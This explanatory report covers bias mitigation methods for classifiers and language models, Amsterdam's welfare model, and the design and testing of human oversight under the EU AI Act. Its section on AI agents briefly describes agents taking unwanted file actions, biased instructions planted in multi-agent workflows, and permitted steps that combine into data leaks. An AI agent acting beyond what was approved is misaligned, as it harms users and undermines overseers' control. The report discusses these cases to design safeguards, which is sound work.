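Bias mitigation methods often fail to improve fairness, and they often reduce predictive performance. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 methods on eight tasks, using data on income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and health care. Predictive performance fell significantly in 53 percent of the combinations they examined, while fairness improved significantly in only 46 percent. Both got worse in 25 percent. No method came first in more than 30 percent of cases, so a team has to compare several on its own data rather than choose one by reputation.

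A later comparison, *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined how eight methods affected each group. It covered 44 tasks from the same five sources and repeated each test 20 times. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, for three of the methods on the 32 tasks with a single protected attribute. Adversarial debiasing trains a model alongside a second one that tries to guess people's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the guesses are correct.

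| Method | Where it acts | True positive rate, advantaged group | True positive rate, disadvantaged group | False positive rate, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reweighing | Data | −5.8 | +5.5 | +3.8 |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | −4.9 | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| Equalised odds processing | Output | −4.3 | +2.5 | +5.7 |

If a lender's true positive rate fell by 5.8 points for group A, it would refuse 371 more of that group's 6,400 repayers, while a rise of 5.5 points for group B would lead it to approve 77 more of that group's 1,400. When the advantaged group is larger, a method that lowers that group's rate and raises the other's by a similar amount can deny loans to many more creditworthy people than it helps.

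These averages may not hold for a real lender. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting mitigation methods, cites research that found three popular datasets unsuitable for comparing such methods. All three are among the five used here, and one, on German credit, has only 1,000 records.

### Levelling down

Critics object that some methods achieve equality by levelling down, which means making results worse for one group, or for everyone, without helping anybody. In the lending example, the lender could raise group A's threshold until it approved only 80 percent of that group's repayers. The gap would disappear, but another 640 creditworthy people would be refused loans and nobody in group B would gain. The lender might even prefer this. It would lose 640 in earnings from those repayers, but it would make up the loss if the stricter threshold also prevented 128 defaults.

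Researchers have found levelling down in image and language tasks, but a 2025 comparison by Chen and colleagues found a different pattern in tabular data. Across 256 combinations of method and task, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose significantly in 142 and fell in 11. The advantaged group's rate fell in 130 and rose in 19. The methods mostly moved benefits from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one, which Chen and colleagues call a zero-sum trade-off. They warn that it may turn people against fairness measures.

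Applying one of the methods only to the disadvantaged group still helped that group, left the other group's results unchanged, and gave about the same overall accuracy as applying it to everybody. The average selection rate was only 0.01 higher. This shows that levelling down is avoidable, but the approach treats people differently according to their group, so it raises the same legal problem as separate thresholds. It also requires extra favourable decisions, which a lender can make but an employer with a fixed number of vacancies can't.

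A team can guard against levelling down by adding another pass mark, for example that no group's true positive rate may fall by more than 1 percentage point. Improving the data is the approach most likely to meet it. In the image benchmark, randomly altering the training pictures to make them more varied improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets, although that technique wasn't designed to reduce bias.

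### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's Smart Check shows how a careful bias correction can fail once a system is in use. The city began designing the system in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find more applications with real errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The training data came from 3,400 past investigations.

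The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project. A council of 15 welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment. The council thought it was disproportionate to score every applicant with an algorithm when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

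The city then had to choose a fairness measure. Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which point in different directions:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

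The city chose the measure in the first row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice had a weakness because only about 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data did not merit investigation, compared with 53 percent of the Dutch applicants. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure in the first row to 13.7 percent, the system would still have flagged about 34 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation, compared with 26 percent of such Dutch applicants.

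The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The model was more likely to wrongly flag migrants and men, whereas the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. After the city reweighted the training data, internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The city reported in the Algorithm Register that the system treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

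Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that correcting for migration background would not protect against bias based on combinations of characteristics. The system could still discriminate against migrant women, for example, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications with real problems. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain why the bias had reversed direction. The training labels were partly subjective, and chance may also have contributed. Assuming half the applicants were women, the pilot's 22 percent higher rate of wrong flags for women would be within the margin of error if the model wrongly flagged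 15 percent of the men, but too large to attribute to chance if it wrongly flagged 30 percent.

The project team wanted another 12 months of testing, but the official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It then went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased.

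People involved still disagree about that decision. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the caseworkers' process has biases too, and the consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the Dutch university magazine Cursor, quotes the researcher Hilde Weerts, who argues that preventing discrimination means addressing its deeper causes instead of adding an optimisation step afterwards.

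The pilot could not settle the disagreement. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with. Another city could avoid this by sending a random share of applications to caseworkers during the pilot. It should also decide beforehand how large a gap would end the trial.

### Instructions and name removal for language models

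A company that rents a language model usually can't retrain it, but it can instruct the model to ignore race and gender. Such instructions work in simple tests but can fail in more realistic ones. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs that differed only in the candidate's apparent race or gender, and four anti-bias instructions reduced the gaps in interview rates to almost nothing. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gaps reached 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

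Small changes to the task made these gaps appear or disappear. Three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about the technology company Meta. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10 percent of candidates. Employers therefore have to test the exact prompt they will use and retest it after every change.

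Later work found similar weaknesses in using prompts to reduce bias. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to score 60 Japanese-style CVs under male and female names. Women's names raised the overall score by an average of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard name and gender reduced this advantage by 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from no effect, though the researchers tried only one wording. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that no prompt-based method it tested consistently stopped a model's existing biases from carrying over into its answers.

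Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the difference in Hoffstedde and colleagues' experiment, as it was bound to, because the male and female versions were otherwise identical. Real CVs contain other clues. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates who listed a historically Black college on an otherwise anonymous CV. Redaction can also disrupt a system unexpectedly. GPT-4o refused to assess 42 percent of the CVs in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder.

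Even a successful correction may cover only one of the decisions that matter. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models rated women as more qualified and more hirable than men but recommended lower pay for them. An employer that checked only interview rates would miss the difference in pay. Neither of the two prompt-based corrections in the paper was effective.

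### Changing the language model itself

Developers with access to a model's internals can try to remove the information that causes the bias. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about different groups and used the difference to find a direction associated with race and another associated with gender. During each decision, software moves the activations to a neutral midpoint along each direction:

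v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the change, every candidate has the value b along that direction.

The gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in all the realistic tests, and usually below 1 point. The method also worked when a candidate's college was the only clue to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. This is the strongest of these results for hiring, but the researchers compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women. Employers also can't use the method on a model whose internals they can't access.

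Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on selected examples) has also produced good results on benchmarks. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. They taught these to three models through examples and further training, or had the models use them to revise their own answers. The best combinations reduced average bias to as little as 2 percent while keeping 90 percent accuracy on reasoning tests. They also reduced some kinds of bias that the training had not covered. However, anti-bias prompts had also done well in simple tests, so an employer would still need to repeat the experiment with its own CVs and prompts.

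*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) points out that several earlier studies compared a model fine-tuned on corrected text with the original model. Because they did not also fine-tune a copy on the uncorrected text, any improvement may have come from the extra training instead of the corrections.

### Workflows with several steps

Some systems use one language model to draft an answer, a second to criticise it and a third to revise it. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested this arrangement for bias against African American English. The arrangement produced the smallest gap between dialects for all three models tested, and almost no gap for one. The extra steps make each answer slower and more expensive.

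Adding steps to a workflow also creates more places where bias can enter. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) planted biased instructions in parts of a workflow. GPT-5.4 was barely affected, while Gemini 3 was the most susceptible. A judging step sharply reduced the effect when only the predicting model had received the biased instruction. The susceptible models did worst when all the language models had received it.

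In medicine, Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, gave DeepSeek V3 a web search and a library of cases with experts' diagnoses, then varied only the patient's stated race. Most of their bias measures improved, but they tested only ten cases. The library also contained expert lists like those the researchers used for scoring, so the system may have been looking up answers rather than reasoning more fairly. Two of the measures were average p-values, which depend on the number of repetitions as well as the size of a difference, so they are a poor guide to how much bias remained.

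For decisions based on tabular data, such as most lending decisions, a language model may be the wrong tool. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional bias mitigation methods with eight that put selected examples in a language model's prompt. On data about income, reoffending and credit card defaults, the conventional methods were 11 percent more accurate on average and had fairness gaps about half as large. Using stronger language models did not change the result. Fine-tuning on all the training data helped but gave no significant fairness advantage over the conventional methods.

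Li and colleagues also found a reason why earlier studies got better results. Those studies had tested language models on artificial samples with equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. Switching to such samples improved the measured fairness of the same methods by 36 to 138 percent. A lender should therefore test any correction on the mix of applicants it receives, in which group B might be one person in five.

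## Designing human oversight

The lender's less discriminatory model still gets 1,550 of every 10,000 decisions wrong, as many as the model it replaced. Human oversight should catch some of these errors before they do harm. To design it, the team decides when a person acts, which cases they see, what they can do about a wrong output, and who that person is. A mistake in one of these choices can undo the others, since even a well-trained loan officer with full authority can't correct a refusal they never see.

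Adding human oversight to an AI system does not exempt its provider from the rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

### When a person acts

DIN, the German standards body, published the draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October. The full draft is on sale, but its public table of contents lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring.

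In retrospective review, a person examines outputs after they have taken effect. This suits large volumes because the reviewer can look at a sample. But the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions (EDPS) points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the harm may already have happened, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their case. By the time a reviewer finds that a loan was wrongly refused, for example, the applicant may have taken a more expensive one elsewhere. If the sample reveals a pattern, the lender should go back through the cases it didn't sample.

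In alert-triggered intervention, a person acts when an alert flags a case. This saves labour but makes oversight depend on the alert. The EDPS warns that organisations often assume a system will hand unusual cases to a person even though nobody has built a mechanism for it. A welfare system, for example, needs an explicit rule that alerts a caseworker when tax records contradict a claimant's declared income.

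Continuous monitoring means watching the system while it runs, as a nurse might watch the order of an emergency queue. It offers the best chance of stepping in before harm occurs, but people are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that a job can be so dull that a normal person can't help losing concentration. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone.

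Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), classifies oversight differently in its guide to Article 14. With a "human in the loop", someone validates every output before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts and someone can reverse the action later. AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even at high volumes, because some harm to people's rights is hard to undo. The guide is not binding, and Article 14 only requires measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Checking every output can also be less effective than checking a well-chosen sample, as the lending example below shows.

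### When events move too fast

An overseer can prevent harm only if this inequality holds:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm occurs

A system that blocks suspicious card payments may have to respond within a second. If a bank employee needs six minutes to assess a payment, a better screen will not let them review it in time. The draft standard has headings on the reaction timeframe and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so a provider should expect to address both.

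One solution is for people to set limits in advance, such as a maximum loan or dose, and build them in so that the system can't exceed them. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the technology association VDE, lists such constraints among providers' duties. Another solution is to delay the effect of the system's decision, for instance by holding a suspicious payment instead of rejecting it. In AESIA's example of a smart insulin pump, the doctor has time to check the proposed dose because they validate or adjust it before the patient refills the pump.

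If neither is possible, the system needs an automatic way to reach a safe state, followed by a quick human review. The safe state depends on the use. The lender can stop its model and let applications wait for an officer. Stopping a system that pays benefits could leave people without money for food, so its safe state might be to keep paying the last approved amount.

Suddenly handing control to a person is a poor substitute for any of these. The overseer has to work out what is happening when there is least time, often after hours in which nothing needed their attention.

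### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A deferral rule passes some cases to a person and lets the system decide the rest. The simplest uses a confidence threshold:

pass the case to a person if q < τ

Here q is the model's estimate of the probability that its decision is right, and τ is a threshold the team chooses. If p is the applicant's probability of repaying, q equals p for an approval and 1 − p for a refusal. The applicant in the additive model example had a 43 percent chance of repaying and was refused, so q is 57 percent. With τ at 75 percent, the case would go to a loan officer.

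Suppose this rule sends 2,000 of the lender's 10,000 applications to officers, and the model is wrong in 700 of them. The officers correct 40 percent of the model's errors in these cases but also reverse 5 percent of its correct decisions. Each review takes six minutes. The table compares this rule with two others, assuming the officers perform equally well on all cases.

| Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Right decisions reversed | Net errors removed | Hours |
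|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 with low confidence | 700 | 280 | 65 | 215 | 200 |
| 2,000 chosen at random | 310 | 124 | 85 | 39 | 200 |
| All 10,000 | 1,550 | 620 | 423 | 197 | 1,000 |

Reviewing every case takes five times as long as reviewing only the uncertain ones and removes fewer errors on balance. In the other 8,000 cases, the officers would correct 340 of the 850 errors but reverse about 358 of the 7,150 right decisions.

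If c is the catch rate and f is the share of right decisions that officers reverse, then:

net errors removed = c × errors − f × right decisions

For the 2,000 uncertain cases, the gain disappears when c falls to 65 / 700, or 9.3 percent. Below that, the officers do more harm than good. By the same formula, a group of cases is worth reviewing only if its error rate is above f / (c + f), which is 11.1 percent here. The error rate among the 8,000 confident cases is 10.6 percent, so reviewing them would do slightly more harm than good.

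These officers would fail the lender's Article 14 test. If they barely passed it, correcting 60 percent of errors and overturning 10 percent of right outputs, they would remove a net 290 errors from the uncertain cases. The real figures could be worse than in the test because cases that are hard for the model may be hard for people too, so the lender should measure both rates on deferred cases only.

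The sum also counts all errors equally. In the earlier profit figures, a repaid loan earned 1 and a default lost 5. Suppose all 280 corrections gave loans to people who would repay, and all 65 wrong reversals gave loans to people who would default. The lender would gain 280 and lose 325, a net loss of 45 before paying for the officers' 200 hours. It should know this cost before deciding whether giving loans to the 280 people who deserved them justifies it.

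A more basic weakness of a confidence threshold is that no officer sees the 850 errors the model makes confidently, more than half of the total. The lender can add a random sample of confident cases to the queue. A sample of 400 would take another 40 hours and contain about 42 errors, enough to reveal a large pattern but not a subtle one. The lender should also check whether the model's confidence is equally reliable for groups A and B. If the model is overconfident about group B, fewer of its errors about that group will reach an officer. If it is underconfident, creditworthy applicants in group B will wait longer for their loans.

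### Rules that learn an overseer's strengths

A threshold takes account only of the model's confidence. It may send an officer a case that the officer is even less likely to get right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, instead train two functions: a classifier, which predicts the outcome, and a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or the expert decides. Training aims to minimise the errors of the two together:

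share of cases the model keeps and gets wrong + share it passes on and the person gets wrong

The ideal rejector hands a case to a person when that person is more likely than the model to be right. Suppose the model is 70 percent likely to be right about a self-employed applicant, while officers, who can read the business accounts, are right about such applicants 80 percent of the time. The rejector sends this case to an officer. For an applicant with almost no credit history, the model might be right 60 percent of the time and officers 55 percent, so the rejector leaves the decision to the model. A rule that sent officers every case where the model was less than 75 percent likely to be right would have sent them both.

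Computers can't easily minimise this total directly, so Mozannar and Sontag minimised a smoother quantity, which they proved leads to the same best pair of functions given enough data. In practice, they also added a setting that makes the classifier concentrate less on cases the expert already gets right. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) notes that this setting encourages a clearer division of labour but removes the mathematical guarantee.

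The main difficulty is getting enough data, because the rule has to learn from the overseers' own decisions on cases with known outcomes, and few organisations have many of those. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) proposes choosing which cases to show the expert so that fewer labels are needed, though its theoretical results assume that some pair of functions in the chosen family fits the data perfectly. The shortage is worse for lenders, who don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

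The learned rule can also go out of date. If the officer who understands business accounts leaves, the rule will keep sending self-employed applicants to colleagues who may be no better than the model. The team should retest the rule whenever staff or procedures change substantially. A confidence threshold is usually a better starting point, and a learned rule justifies the extra work only if it performs better on new cases.

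### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and limits how often the set omits the right answer. Sterz and colleagues describe using it for deferral, where the system decides if the set contains one answer and a person chooses if it contains several.

For the lender, with a limit of 10 percent, it works like this:

1. The team takes 999 past cases that it did not use in training. For each one, it records the probability the model gave to what actually happened.
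2. It finds the 100th lowest of these probabilities. Suppose it is 30 percent.
3. For a new applicant, the set includes every outcome to which the model gives at least 30 percent.

An applicant with an 85 percent chance of repaying gets a set containing only "repay", so the lender approves the loan automatically. For an applicant with a 43 percent chance, both "repay" and "default" pass the limit, so an officer decides.

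The guarantee is that, on average, at least 90 percent of the sets contain the true outcome. The error rate among automatic decisions can still exceed 10 percent, because a set with both outcomes can't be wrong and all the misses therefore occur among the automatic decisions. If 2,000 of 10,000 applicants get sets with both outcomes and the sets miss in 1,000 cases, the error rate among the 8,000 automatic decisions is 12.5 percent.

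The average can also hide a difference between groups. If the miss rate is 8 percent for the 8,000 applicants in group A and 18 percent for the 2,000 in group B, the average is still 10 percent. The team can calculate a separate limit for each group, but that faces the same legal obstacles as separate approval thresholds. The guarantee also holds only while new applicants resemble the past cases, and a recession could change that.

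Prediction sets are more useful when there are several possible answers, such as the five priority levels in some emergency departments. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposes that experts choose only from the set. A larger set omits the right answer less often but leaves the expert with a harder choice, so the method searches for the best balance. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) describes a large study in which experts did worse when they could choose an answer outside the set.

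In a high-risk system, that restriction conflicts with Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to disregard the output. A hospital could have nurses choose from the set by default, but let them choose an option outside it by taking a deliberate extra step. It would also have to teach staff how to use the sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) presents evidence that people can benefit from them, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use one is not well defined. A set containing "urgent" and "standard" doesn't indicate which is more likely.

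### What an overseer can do

The draft standard lists four intervention functions: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. They closely follow the European Commission's *Article 14*, which says overseers must be able to do each of these things and also decide not to use the system. The lender could provide them as follows.

| Function | What happens at the lender | What the software needs |
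|---|---|---|
| Disregard | An officer decides from the file as if there were no score | A way to complete an application without the score |
| Override | An officer replaces a refusal with an approval before it goes out | A final decision that every later step uses in place of the model's |
| Reverse | The lender withdraws a refusal it has already sent | A list of everyone who received the decision, and every system that stored it |
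| Move to a safe state | A manager stops all automatic decisions | A stop control, and a manual process with enough staff |

The ability to reverse a decision is the hardest part of human oversight to build. If a lender has already reported a loan refusal to a credit bureau, correcting its own database does not help the applicant with the next lender.

Each function needs an end-to-end test. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an overseer's decision that nobody acts on. The lender could override ten refusals in a test environment and check that the applicants get approval letters. It could also stop the model without warning on a normal working day and see whether applications reach an officer.

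If accepting the system's refusal takes one click but overriding it takes a written justification and a second form, busy officers will accept more refusals. Asking for one short reason in both cases removes that imbalance. AESIA adds that the system should record both its proposal and the person's final decision.

### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in camera footage with a database of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two can work for the same organisation or different ones, and one can be the system's operator. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule as disproportionate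 in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the fields where a false match can do the most harm.

The EDPS distinguishes between sequential checks, where a second person reviews the first person's decision, and parallel checks, where two people judge the case without knowing each other's answer. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, would wrongly confirm 10 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm only 1 percent. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and goes along with 60 percent of the wrong confirmations, both confirm 6 percent.

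A parallel check therefore fits the word "separately" better. The draft standard has headings on reviewers' independence and on technically preventing the use of unreviewed matches. Hiding each reviewer's answer from the other doesn't make their mistakes fully independent, since both may be looking at the same blurred picture. The check also rejects some correct matches. If each reviewer confirms 95 percent of true matches and their mistakes are independent, both confirm only about 90 percent.

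The law doesn't require the lender to use two people, and doing so for all 2,000 uncertain cases would double the 200 hours. The lender could reserve a second officer for large loans or for cases where the first officer wants to override the model but isn't sure.

### Authority, training and workload

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- They have the power to change the system's effects.
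- They know enough about the case and the system to recognise a risk and what would reduce it.
- They are in control of their own actions, which includes being able to stay attentive.
- They intend to reduce the risk.

This is a conceptual argument, not an experimental result, but it helps explain two failures that the EDPS describes. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but a working override button would not have solved the problems they faced: heavy workloads, little training, no clear guidance on when to make changes, and some local managers who discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

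Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and often sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the fourth condition was not met, because performance targets rewarded the number issued and many employees processed them without a proper review. A lender would repeat the mistake if it paid officers by the number of files closed or counted every override against the model's budget.

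An organisation can test in advance whether its officers have the authority to override a model by asking what happens to an officer whose override turns out badly. If a lender warns an officer when an applicant they approved against the model's recommendation defaults, but warns nobody for confirming a wrongful refusal, officers are safer agreeing with the model. The lender should judge officers on the quality of their decisions over many cases, including the wrongful refusals they let through.

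Training should cover the system's limits, the procedure for intervening and examples of its failures. The EDPS also recommends telling overseers which kind of error to watch for, because missing a cancer and blocking a legitimate payment have very different consequences. For the lender, that means showing officers real cases in which the model refused someone who would have repaid, and the evidence in each file that should have raised doubts.

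AESIA suggests that providers build a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, so that the deployer can see whether staff notice. It would restrict this mode to test environments, because a planted error in live work could become a real one. Airport security does test staff during live work. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A lender could do the same safely by inventing whole applicants, so that no real person loses a loan if an officer confirms the planted error. The software would have to remove the invented file before any letter or payment goes out.

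The design should also limit workload. If assessing an alert takes two minutes, one overseer can handle at most 30 an hour. If 40 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 10 an hour, and after six hours a new alert waits two hours. The draft standard includes a heading on overload. The lender should decide in advance whether to respond to overload by adding officers, making applicants wait longer or halting automatic decisions. Without such a rule, officers will probably spend less time on each file. Cutting the review from six minutes to three would save 100 hours, but it would be worse than no review if the catch rate fell below 9.3 percent.

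### Showing the case before the advice

An overseer who sees "refuse" at the top of the screen may read the rest of the file looking for reasons to agree. To avoid this, the software can withhold the score until the overseer has entered a provisional decision, as in one of the forcing designs in the meal experiment. The EDPS suggests this order for tasks that are not urgent, partly because comparing the provisional and final decisions shows how often the advice changes people's minds.

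Forcing designs take extra time and can make good advice less useful, so the lender could use this one only for the 2,000 deferred cases. An independent judgement is most useful in those cases because the model is least reliable on them.

If officers know that they receive only deferred, uncertain cases, they also know that many of the model's decisions on those cases are wrong, and they may overturn more of the correct ones. Mixing in the 400 confident cases without labelling them makes receiving a case a weaker sign that the model's decision is wrong.

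Small details can undermine the order of the screens. The button for accepting the model's decision should not be larger, brighter or already selected.

### Approval points for AI agents

An AI agent uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out in several steps, with tools such as databases and email. Suppose the lender's agent collects documents, checks them and drafts letters, taking 30 actions per application. If a reviewer spent 20 seconds approving each action, 10,000 applications would take about 1,670 hours, more than eight times as long as reviewing the uncertain cases.

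People respond to such volumes by approving without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. The task is also harder than judging one loan. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, the approver has to keep track of the agent's goal, its plan and all its previous actions, which current interfaces are not designed to support.

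The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges that continuous oversight of all agents is impractical at scale. It describes four levels of human involvement. A person can approve every action, approve significant steps such as payments, approve only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, or observe and audit afterwards. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, together with regular checks that the approvers are still effective.

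*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) turns this idea into a pattern called the approval gate. The software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Two properties determine where an action belongs: whether anyone can undo it, and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. For the lender's agent, the gate might look like this:

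| Action | Can the lender undo it? | Harm if wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the applicant's file | Nothing to undo | Low | Allow |
| Save a draft letter | Yes | Low | Allow |
| Change the income on record | Yes, if the old figure is kept | High | Ask a person |
| Send a refusal in an uncertain case | Only partly | High | Ask a person |
| Send the file to an unknown address | No | High | Block |

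The gate will block harmless actions or let dangerous ones through if the categories are too broad, but very narrow categories make the lists a lot of work to maintain.

Large companies already use similar arrangements. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's version can also return control to a person, who changes the details of an action before it goes ahead. The report also lists the option of having a person approve the whole plan before the agent starts. For the lender, that would mean one decision per application instead of 30, but the lender would need a rule that stops the agent if it departs from the plan.

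Sorting actions one at a time misses harm that arises from their combination. Reading a customer database and sending an email are each normal, but doing one after the other may leak customers' data. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes software outside the agent that estimates the probability of a violation from the agent's identity, everything it has done so far and its proposed next action. The software calls in a person only when that history warrants it. The paper does not test the idea experimentally, and estimating the probabilities accurately remains an open problem. But simple versions are easy to build, such as a rule that requires approval for any external email after the agent has opened a credit file.

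The approval request then has to contain what the person needs to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that this information may lie outside the action, so requests should show consequences. "Send this applicant's bank statements to someone outside the company" is easier to judge than "Send email to j.smith". The paper also cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software carries out. The lender's system should therefore tie each approval to the exact recipient and content, and ask again if either changes.

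Some sensitive actions should be blocked in advance rather than left for a person to approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules for an agent, and 114 of the 140 rules required the agent to ask before acting. For private data, 23 of 35 participants chose to be asked, although a ban would have blocked every unwanted use and nothing the task required. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that the agent carried out under these rules. If an agent never needs a type of action for its job, the organisation should block it and save people's attention for cases that need judgement.

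Some tools use past approvals to decide what an agent may do without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. If a tired officer approves 50 changes to income records without opening the files, a tool that learns from those approvals will let the agent make similar changes without asking.

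## Testing whether human oversight works

A loan officer can have enough time, a working override button and the authority to use it, and still approve the model's mistakes. Good design lets overseers correct errors, but testing is needed to measure how often they do. Researchers have run such tests on professionals in hiring, lending and medicine. Some overseers performed better than the system alone and better than they did unaided, while others accepted most of the system's errors.

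### Professionals overseeing a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers stop a system from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job, and to play a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people, with details such as gender, nationality, income and an interview score, and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or repaid more.

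Of the professionals, 460 chose without help. Another 477 had recommendations from a generic AI system, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The other 474 had a "fair" system that did not use gender or nationality. The researchers had first tried reweighing the training data, but could not protect both characteristics at once. They told participants which kind of system they had and how much weight it gave each characteristic.

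The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, and neither had much influence. Even when a system's preference was strongest, they followed it only 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, though the advice still changed who got chosen.

| | Without AI | With the fair system | With the generic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Professionals favoured women | The preference for women shrank | The preference for women shrank overall, and male professionals began to favour men |
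| Nationality | German professionals favoured Germans, and Italian professionals favoured neither group | No clear change | Choices shifted towards Germans, most of all among Italian professionals |

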